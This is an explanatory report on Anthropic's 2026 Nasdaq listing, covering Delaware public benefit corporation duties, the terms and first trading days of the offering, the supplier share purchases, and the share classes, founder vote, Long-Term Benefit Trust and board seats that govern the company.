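# Anthropic's stock market listing and public-market pressure on a benefit corporation

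## What a stock market listing and benefit corporation status require

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which raises the question of what happens to that purpose once anyone can buy its shares.

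Federal securities law and the exchange's own rules govern what a listed company must publish. The corporation law of the state where the company is incorporated determines what its directors owe and to whom. Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware.

### What changes when a company lists

A private company has a good deal of control over who owns it, but it gives that up in an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Buyers get a prospectus, the legal document that describes the company and its risks, and the shares then trade on an exchange. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026) and reported selling 1.127 billion of them when the sale closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). Shareholders can resell to pension funds, hedge funds or individuals, none of whom have to care about the company's mission.

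The company must also publish its results on a timetable. US public companies must currently file a report on Form 10-Q for each of the first three quarters and a fuller annual report in place of the fourth, according to a press release from the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC (2026)). The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposal would let companies report every six months instead, on a new Form 10-S. This form would require the same types of disclosure as the quarterly one, according to Cohen, Downes and colleagues (2026) in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*. The change was still only a proposal on 24 November 2026, so Anthropic reports every three months for now. On that date, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented a group of Wharton professors' argument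 that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

A listed company must report certain events, such as a change of chief executive or the completion of a large acquisition, within four business days rather than waiting for its quarterly report. Nasdaq's rules go further and call for prompt disclosure of material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy or sell. American law does not impose a general duty to disclose everything important at once, however, so a company can often lawfully stay silent as long as it does not mislead investors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects informal pressure to matter as much as the formal duty. He told the Associated Press (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*) that listing will bring out a lot more information because many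 people will be asking questions and companies will want investors' trust.

Shareholders who dislike what they read can vote, sell or sue. They vote on directors, mergers and changes to the charter, the company's founding document. They have also been able to put their own proposals to the annual meeting, although the SEC moved in September 2026 to scrap the rules on those proposals (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). Voting counts for less at Anthropic than at most companies, because a single founder share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and a separate trust elects certain directors. If enough holders sell, the price falls, new capital costs the company more, and employees who hold stock are poorer. Whether a lawsuit can succeed depends on the directors' legal duties.

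### What directors of an ordinary company owe

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward the company and its shareholders. The standard position is that directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek to maximize its long-term value for shareholders, and may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

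The best-known application to a company with some public-spirited aims is *eBay v. Newmark*, decided in 2010 by the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court. Craigslist let people post most classified ads free and showed little interest in earning more. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, held most of the stock, and the auction company eBay held 28.4%. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men used their control of the board to adopt several defences, including a "poison pill". If eBay bought more shares, this plan would let the other stockholders buy new ones at a discount, which would shrink eBay's stake. Newmark and Buckmaster said the pill would preserve Craigslist's culture of community service after their deaths. Chancellor William Chandler struck it down. He reasoned that they had chosen a for-profit form, which obliged them to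 promote the company's value for its stockholders.

The ruling is narrower than is often assumed. Chandler did not order Craigslist to start charging for its notices, and he upheld another of the defences, a board whose members come up for election in different years. Directors of ordinary companies often give up short-term profit, and judges allow it as long as the directors can connect the sacrifice to the company's long-term value, which they usually can with a competent lawyer's help. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they defended a measure aimed at a fellow shareholder by openly saying that they were not trying to make the shareholders money.

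Directors have much less discretion when the company is for sale. In 1985 the cosmetics maker Revlon faced a hostile bid, and its board agreed terms with a friendlier buyer, partly to protect people who held the company's notes. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled the following year that once a sale of control is under way, the board must get the best price reasonably available for stockholders. Lawyers call this the Revlon duty, and Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) restates it in nearly those terms. Gadinis illustrates the duty with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, Gadinis told Ortutay, they would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation.

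### How the benefit corporation statute works

In 2013, Delaware created a separate form, the public benefit corporation, for companies that want to avoid this. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the rules in a few pages, as sections 361 to 368 of the General Corporation Law. Ordinary corporation law applies except where those sections change it.

First, section 362 requires the charter to identify one or more specific public benefits, defined as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The definition is broad and includes artistic, religious, medical and technological effects, among others. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contained its prospectus, the company exists to develop and maintain advanced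 AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits over the long term. This purpose specifies the technology but very little else, so a board could claim in good faith to be following it whether it slowed down the company's research or sped it up.

The balancing duty in section 365(a) requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit. The statute does not weight or rank these interests. It also does not define who is materially affected, which could include nearly everyone if a company expects its product to transform the economy.

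Section 365(b) protects directors who make these balancing decisions. Directors who inform themselves and have no conflict of interest meet their duty to the company and its stockholders, unless nobody of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve what they decided. This is a low bar, because it is enough that one sensible person would have agreed. Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would have done so at an ordinary company. Where there is no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' personal liability, unless the charter provides otherwise. Those rules let a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for honest mistakes. A court can still issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, but a director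 who merely neglects the balance is unlikely to owe damages.

Under Section 365(b), people who are not stockholders also cannot enforce the public benefit. Directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in that benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Humanity is the beneficiary named in Anthropic's charter but has no standing to enforce it. Someone harmed by a Claude model might sue the company under consumer or injury law, but could not sue the directors for giving the harm too little weight.

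Section 366 requires the company to report to stockholders at least once every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The report must include the objectives the board set, the standards it chose for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore judges the company against goals and standards it chose itself. No auditor has to check the result, and the section sets no penalty for a poor one. A company may commit in its charter or bylaws to report more often, publish the statement, or use an outside standard or certifier. A commitment to report more often would matter more for a listed company than a commitment to publish, since any stockholder can already share the statement. A listed company files eight sets of financial results over two years but can meet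 section 366 with one statement. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that AI executives are well placed to choose the standards. She told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley's belief that their work is good for humanity might not even ask the right questions.

Public benefit corporations are often confused with Certified B Corps, partly because a public benefit corporation may choose to use an outside certifier. A Certified B Corp holds a private certificate of social and environmental conduct from B Lab, a non-profit organisation. It can lose the certificate, or let it lapse, without any change in its directors' duties. A public benefit corporation is a legal form that binds the directors whether or not an outsider has inspected the company. It lasts until the stockholders vote to drop it, and since 2020 the statute has not required a supermajority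 for that vote. Anthropic claims the legal form in its prospectus.

### The first ruling on a sale of control

For thirteen years almost nobody tested these provisions in court. The first ruling on how they fit with the Revlon duty came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The fullest account of the ruling is a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026).

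Early in 2025, MPower Financing, a benefit corporation that lends to international students at American universities, was running out of cash. Its loan terms required it to hold at least $17 million by 31 January, and it had tried and failed to raise equity. Two funds that already held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its stock offered new money on the condition that they could convert their debt into shares, at a price that ended up at $2.25. Investors in 2021 had paid $15.50. Full conversion would give the two funds about 85% of the company. A committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for better offers and accepted the deal in March. No stockholder vote took place, although holders of more than half the stock had objected in writing and demanded one, and the chief executive and the company's own lawyers had recommended one. Holders of roughly 30% of the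 stock sued.

Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the case. He held that Revlon does not apply to directors of a benefit corporation as a rule of conduct, because they cannot be required to make price their primary objective when section 365(a) requires them to balance price against other interests. He then applied the protection in section 365(b) and put the burden on the stockholders to allege facts showing that it did not apply. They had conceded that the committee was disinterested and attacked only its search for a better price. Cook suggested that they would have had to show an unreasonable failure to become informed about all three interests, including those of the students and the public purpose. He treated the "ordinary, sound judgment" test as close to the old doctrine of waste, under which the company must have received literally nothing for what it gave.

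The case is an odd first victory for the public-benefit form, because the directors were accepting a rescue that handed the company to its lenders, not turning down a rich bidder for the sake of the students. The balancing duty helped them because the investors' complaint was only about money. Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the ruling. Cook ruled on the complaint alone, before any evidence, and the plaintiffs had made large concessions. They had not used their right to inspect the company's books and records before suing, an omission the judge pointed out twice. He left open whether a court reviewing a sale of control should ask if the board's balancing fell within a range of reasonableness. A higher court may also disagree with his ruling. The ruling did not address the separate duties of a controlling stockholder, an important gap for a company like Anthropic, where one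 holder has most of the general vote.

### Who may sue over the balance, and what it costs to qualify

Section 367 requires plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either that 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a plaintiff would need 24,097 shares to meet section 367's $2 million threshold, or about one in every 47,000 sold in the offering. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the value of the whole company at that price at $1.5 trillion. A 2% stake would then be worth $30 billion, about 15,000 times the $2 million threshold. The true value of a 2% stake is somewhat lower, because section 367 counts only outstanding shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned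 range* (2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as a fully diluted value, so it also includes shares that staff options and similar rights would create. The $2 million threshold is the lower of the two for any listed company worth more than $100 million. If Anthropic's share price halved, a plaintiff would need about 48,200 shares to meet it.

The $2 million threshold applies only at listed companies. In May 2026, when private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, stockholders who thought its directors had neglected the balance would have needed about $19 billion of stock between them to sue. When Anthropic listed on 19 November, the threshold fell to $2 million. In this one respect, listing made the public purpose easier to enforce. An advocacy group with a rich donor could now qualify, and so could a few hundred small holders acting together.

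The section's wording has become stricter, however. The older text, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), provided only that holders above the threshold could bring a derivative suit, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The current text, in force since 2020, bars anyone below the threshold from bringing "any individual, derivative or any other type of action" to enforce the balance. Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), a guide for lawyers, gives the same interpretation. The usual conditions for derivative suits still apply, including that the plaintiff already held stock at the time of the disputed decision. Our advocacy group therefore could not buy stock after a decision it opposed and then bring a derivative suit over it.

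The trust that Anthropic set up to guard its purpose gets its power from a single share with no economic rights. On the text of section 367, that share would not entitle the trustees to sue over the balance, because it is far less than 2% of the stock and has no market value to count toward the $2 million. They would have to act through the directors they elect and remove.

Directors must also weigh stockholders' financial interests, so stockholders who want more profit can use the same right. A hedge fund that thought Anthropic was spending too much on caution could buy the 24,097 shares and allege that the directors had neglected those interests. It is easier to imagine investors bringing that suit than paying for one that would reduce their own company's profits.

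### How much the form permits and how much it compels

Section 365(b) would be an obstacle for both kinds of plaintiff. Suppose a board holds back a finished product for six months because it fears harm to people outside the company, and gives up $5 billion in revenue. An ordinary board could probably do this too, but it would have to justify the delay by the company's own long-term interest, such as avoiding lawsuits or preserving its reputation, while a benefit corporation's directors can cite the expected harm to outsiders. If they informed themselves and had no conflict, the hedge fund loses. They can also turn down the highest bidder for the company, which an ordinary board conducting a sale cannot. On this reading, the form does what its designers wanted, and *Drakes Landing* strengthens it.

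Suppose the same board reads the same warnings and releases the product anyway. It is just as informed and disinterested, even if its members hold a great deal of stock, because under section 365(c) that ownership does not by itself create a conflict. The release brings in $5 billion, so nobody can call it waste. The advocacy group loses this case too. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards in takeovers, read the July ruling to mean that benefit corporation directors "can and must balance" the three interests. Their power to balance them is now fairly settled law. The duty to do so requires directors to inform themselves and to issue a statement every two years, but it probably leaves them free to choose either outcome.

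The duty to be informed has some force by itself. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests, and stockholders can ask to inspect such records before they sue. A board that never discussed the public purpose would be in a weaker position than MPower's committee, whose opponents had not inspected its records. Directors who know that a judge may read the minutes might deliberate more carefully, or they might only write better minutes. For Kreps, the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly, and the statute offers little guidance on that situation. No Delaware judge has yet ruled on a complaint that informed directors with no conflict of interest made a benefit corporation's stockholders a great deal of money but gave its public purpose too little weight.

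## How Anthropic went public, December 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading just under a year after the press first reported that the company was preparing an IPO. For the first half of that time, almost everything the public knew about the plan came from reporters' unnamed sources.

### The reports of December 2025

On 2 December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had chosen the law firm Wilson Sonsini to begin work on an IPO that could come as soon as 2026. OODA Loop's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races OpenAI to go public* reproduces the opening of the article, which cites two people with knowledge of the decision. Other people told the newspaper that Anthropic had discussed a listing with big investment banks, but they called the talks preliminary and informal. This suggested that the company was not close to picking its underwriters, the banks that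 buy new shares from a company and resell them to investors. Anthropic was also negotiating a private funding round at a valuation of more than $300 billion.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had not "made any decisions about when or even whether to go public" (Nusca, 2025, *Anthropic plows toward an IPO*). It did not immediately reply to questions from Hajdari, who reported in *Anthropic considers IPO preparations as AI rivalry intensifies* that Anthropic's rival OpenAI was also weighing a listing and playing down any immediate plans. The leak and Anthropic's statement could both have been accurate, since a company can hire lawyers, prepare the paperwork and still decide to stay private.

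### From the draft filing to the price range

Private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in late May, when it raised another $65 billion, according to *Anthropic closes record $65B Series H at a $965B valuation* (2026). Large cloud companies had already promised about $15 billion of that $65 billion.

On 1 June, four days after announcing the May round, Anthropic (2026) made its first official statement about a listing, saying it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. This let the regulator review the document before competitors and the public could read it. The notice gave no price or number of shares. Anthropic said the filing gave it "the option to go public" after the review, subject to market conditions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* (2026) expected a sale within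 the year at a valuation above $965 billion. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic could be one of three American companies to list in 2026 at more than $1 trillion, which no company had ever done on a US exchange.

Anthropic's public filing followed on 26 October. Its cover named Wilson Sonsini as outside counsel, which confirmed the central claim of the December report almost eleven months later. Anthropic had applied to trade on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT" but left the price and number of shares blank. Much of the early coverage focused on the sums involved. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, highlighted planned investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" and losses of more than $80 billion so far that year. The loss figure is misleading if read as money spent. Mowshowitz (2026),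 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explained that Anthropic had issued notes that could convert into its shares. When the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and the company had to book the increase as a loss although no cash left the business.

On 10 November Anthropic opened its roadshow, the round of investor presentations that precedes a sale, with a plan to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). The top of that range valued the company at $1.4 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion that some outlets had reported weeks before, according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026). Shares in AI companies were falling, Democratic gains in the midterm elections had raised fears of stricter regulation, and the Nasdaq had dropped 5.5% the week before. Anthropic had said in June that the sale would depend on market conditions, but it went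 ahead despite the decline. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave the same number of shares and price range on 17 November.

### The terms and the first two days of trading

A day later, Anthropic set the price at $83, above the top of the range, and raised the number of shares to 980 million. The underwriters had an option to buy another 147 million, and had used all of it by the time the sale closed on 20 November. The share counts below come from the company's announcements of the plan, the price and the closing. The gross proceeds for the first two dates are those counts multiplied by the price.

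| | Plan, 10 November | Pricing, 18 November | Closing, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Shares sold by Anthropic | 801.4 million | 956.4 million | 1,103.4 million |
| Shares sold by existing holders | 23.6 million | 23.6 million | 23.6 million |
| Gross proceeds | $57.8 to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |

Anthropic supplied every share added after 10 November. Existing holders received about $2 billion in total, roughly 2% of the public sale.

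Press accounts of how much Anthropic raised differ by nearly $40 billion because they count different things. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the figure at pricing, $81.3 billion, which beat the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. At closing, Anthropic reported $93.5 billion from the public offering and about $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, or $119.5 billion in total. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus, in which the company expected to keep about $117 billion of this after fees and the existing holders' share.

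The 1.127 billion shares in the public offering made up only about 6% of Anthropic's fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Professional investors therefore bought most of it.

Trading began on 19 November. The first trade, at $111.50, was a third above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Within about half an hour the price had fallen to around $97. It closed at $97.17 on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026), giving the company a market value of $1.75 trillion (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for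 the AI startup*, 2026). The next day, a Friday, the shares fell almost to $83 before closing at $88.91, about 20% below the opening trade but still 7% above the offer price.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told these new owners on the first day that the company might hold back. Before ringing the opening bell, he spoke of an "obsession with safety and public benefit", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In a television interview that Huamani quotes, he compared the progress AI now made possible to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and suggested driving at 90 while working out how to do it safely.

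### What the suppliers bought

The buyers in the private sale were Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), they bought 313 million shares at the public price of $83, on the condition that the public offering went through. Their Class N shares have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public but no vote on general matters.

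Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, and the other two make memory and chips for the industry. Anthropic intends to spend the proceeds on general corporate purposes, including computing and infrastructure, so some of the suppliers' money will presumably come back to them as revenue. Broadcom has the most complicated position, because it supplies equipment, has offered to help finance Anthropic's use of it, and now owns about $1 billion of the stock.

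Google and AMD had already agreed to provide nearly half of the $26 billion if certain conditions were met. Google paid about $10 billion, which halved the further $20 billion it had conditionally agreed to provide. AMD paid $2.5 billion in November, which counts toward the up to $5 billion of stock it had agreed to buy in stages as Anthropic received and installed its chips. Zinner calculates from the prospectus that these two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash and cut the financing still available by the same amount. Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions to get that money, but the listing added closer to $105 billion than $117 billion to the financing it had already arranged.

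The suppliers' new shares carry no votes on general matters, so the suppliers cannot use them to elect directors. Their contracts matter more, since they set out when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries release payments, and what happens if it misses its rent. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press the company. But the suppliers have an obvious interest in Anthropic using as much computing power as possible, which a fund that owned only the shares would not necessarily have.

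### Why list with so much cash in hand

Anthropic's leaders gave the cost of computing as their main reason for going public. Three days after the draft filing, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said at a conference that training AI models and running them for customers has a very large upfront cost, that the leading companies will need access to capital over time, and that "the public market is very well suited to that". She declined to say whether Anthropic was racing to list first, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026).

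It is a plausible reason, but the company was not short of money. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The cash it could readily spend may have been lower. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, gives an expected $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after the listing. Subtracting the $117 billion of proceeds leaves about $83 billion. Spending since the summer, or investments that take longer to turn into cash, may explain some of the gap. On either figure, Anthropic could have paid the $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the twelve months after 30 September without public investors' money or any revenue from customers.

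The need is clearer over a longer period. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, total about $900 billion, and according to Phillips about half of that is due before the end of 2030. After the first year's $70.7 billion, about $380 billion is left for the next three and a quarter years, or nearly $120 billion a year. Annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, by Nolan's account, and it also has to cover staff and all other expenses. It was about $47 billion in May, so another year or two of similar growth would cover the bills. If growth stalls, $200 billion covers less than half of what is due by the end of 2030. I think the IPO money is mainly insurance against that case.

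Private investors, who had put in $65 billion in a single round in May, might have given Anthropic the same protection. But the listing raised nearly twice as much, and a listed company can raise more from the market without negotiating a new valuation each time. That seems the best version of the capital argument for listing, and it fits what Daniela Amodei said, which was about access to capital over time rather than an immediate shortage.

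Two other motives, both common to most large listings, can be inferred from the terms of the sale. The first is that listed shares are more useful than private ones for hiring and acquisitions. A researcher weighing a job offer, or the owner of a start-up that Anthropic wants to buy, can look up what the shares are worth and expect to be able to sell them. The second is that listing lets existing holders cash out. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Existing holders supplied few of the shares in the sale itself, but it created a market in which they can sell later.

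These motives affect how much pressure the stock market can put on the company. Anthropic does not need to sell more shares soon, so a fall in the price would not quickly leave it short of cash. Staff who hold stock, and recruiters trying to hire with it, would feel the fall sooner. Anthropic also needs to grow revenue fast enough to pay for computing, but it committed to most of those payments before it listed and would owe them as a private company too.

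### How the expectations of December 2025 turned out

The Financial Times got the law firm and the year right. Its sources described the bank talks as informal, which fits the six months that passed before even a draft filing. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley eventually led the sale. The article forecast one of the largest IPOs ever, which if anything understated the sale's size.

The valuation rose far beyond the figures first discussed. The private round closed above $300 billion, but the price at listing was about five times that figure. Later talk of $2 trillion proved too high, as the valuation reached that level only in the first minutes of trading.

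Nusca had described Anthropic and OpenAI as tied in the race to go public. SpaceX, which by then owned the AI developer xAI, went public before either of them. By June, Axios considered Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and SpaceX in the AI business, largely because Anthropic had pursued corporate customers early, but warned that the lead might not last.

Nusca also asked whether investors would rush to buy shares in a company that had yet to record a profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Investors had both figures more than two weeks before the shares were priced, and they still paid more than the top of the price range.

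## Who holds the votes at Anthropic

The investors who paid $83 a share in November got a claim on Anthropic's profits but almost no say in how the company is run. Seven co-founders hold a narrow majority of the general vote through one special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, uses another special share to choose directors. Anthropic calls this "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" on the cover of its prospectus.

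### Five classes of shares

Many technology companies have multi-class shares, in which some shares carry more votes than others, so control does not follow ownership. These companies usually have two classes, but Anthropic has five and offered only Class A to the public. The table draws on the prospectus cover and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

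| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | No end date; does not convert |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | None stated on the prospectus cover |
| F (founder share) | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders; a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | None | When fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days |
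| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The trust; a single share | Elects and removes the Class T directors, with an exception for one seat | None | No end date |

The founder share has a fixed 50.1% of the vote, so Anthropic can issue new stock without reducing the founders' voting power. Class A holders bear all of the dilution. They can also lose voting weight when other holders sell nonvoting shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, for example, owns nearly 847 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, which have no vote while the fund holds them. If the fund or a partner such as Google sells its shares to an outsider, they become Class A, and the same 49.9% of the vote is spread across more shares.

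The founder share alone carries 50.1% of the total vote, according to the prospectus cover, and the founders' Class A shares add one vote each. Early reports were less clear. In September, The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) described a "combined 50.1%" for the seven founders, which could have included their Class A shares.

Lichtenberg estimates that each of the seven founders held about 240 million Class A shares. According to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), they sold 23.65 million between them in the offering, which leaves them with roughly 1.66 billion. No other existing holders sold stock in the offering. Anthropic's fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares at the offer price, so the founders own about 9% of the company. Their portion of Class A must be higher, because the 18 billion includes Class N stock and staff options. On these figures,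 the founders' own shares give them at least 4.5% of the general vote, bringing their total to nearly 55%.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. After that, the founder share would still carry 50.1% of the votes, and the founders' own shares might add only one percentage point. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could part with 98% of their stock and still have a say over the founder share.

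### How the founders cast their vote

The seven members of Founder LLC are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. They decide by majority, so any four of them control the 50.1%, as Wise pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) on the day of the filing.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the founder share follows the Class A vote in proportion. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes cast support a proposal and 40% oppose it, the founder share also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. This is the only situation in which public investors could decide a general vote while the founder share exists. It should be rare, because seven founders voting yes or no cannot tie unless someone abstains, although a group of six or four could.

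According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the filing, the majority is counted among "continuing founders", so fewer people are needed to control the vote as founders leave. It takes three founders when five remain and two when three remain. If fewer than three remain for 90 days, the founder share lapses and the Class A holders have the whole general vote, while the trust keeps its own share. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though public investors would by then be electing some of the directors.

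Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not one of the seven founders who take part in the founder vote. The prospectus describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder". *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes a comment from the company that "it's still fair" to call him a co-founder. Anthropic wrote that it considers the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

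### The board, seat by seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats, filled in three ways, according to Ortutay's reporting for the Associated Press. The trust alone elects three directors. Stockholders elect another three in the general vote, which in practice means the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh, but that director cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control.

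Other outlets give a simpler account. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The prospectus cover is consistent with both accounts. According to Anthropic, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the authorized board. A majority of seven is four, and the trust elects only three directors freely, so the seventh director must be the fourth Class T director. The word "generally" leaves room for the committee's consent. The trust therefore nominally controls four seats but can fill or empty only three of them against the founders' wishes.

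A majority on the seven-person board takes four votes. The founders need a nominee from the trust to reach that number, but they can block any majority they oppose. If the committee keeps rejecting the trust's nominees, the seat stays empty and the board can split three to three.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), describes the board as it stood on 7 October, before the listing. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock, the kind that private investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been vacant since a resignation in May. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the listed company kept that rule and the seventh seat stayed empty, he would have the deciding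 vote whenever the six directors split evenly.

Anthropic is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. The label is an odd fit, since the founders' votes fill only three of the seven seats, but it exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's usual requirement that independent directors choose or recommend board nominees. Without the exemption, the founders probably couldn't control the committee that determines who fills the seventh seat.

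### From the trust of 2023 to founder control

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents included the first version of the trust, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was not due to elect anyone for two years. Anthropic redesigned it in the meantime and presented the result in 2023, arguing that benefit corporation status was not enough. The law let directors weigh the public interest, but they had little incentive to do so because only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them. The trust was meant to be "a different kind of stockholder", one that would hold directors to the public purpose and had nothing to gain from the share price.

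Its lawyers described how the trust works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They are John Morley, who teaches at Yale Law School, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at Wilson Sonsini, the firm that later handled the listing. The trust would at first choose one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised it a board majority within four years. It is a purpose trust, a Delaware form that serves a stated aim and has no particular beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as the company's.

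The trustees were also to be allowed to request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though Anthropic could refuse to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They also had a right to advance notice of certain major actions, which, according to loops, included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original group. The other trustees at the time of the October filing were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, and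 the fifth seat was vacant. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's on 21 October, five days before the public filing.

The trust got its majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who had been following the promise, judged that it had only "kinda" been kept. The majority ended with the resignation in May, which left the trust's appointees as three of six sitting directors. The trust had not filled the vacancy by early October.

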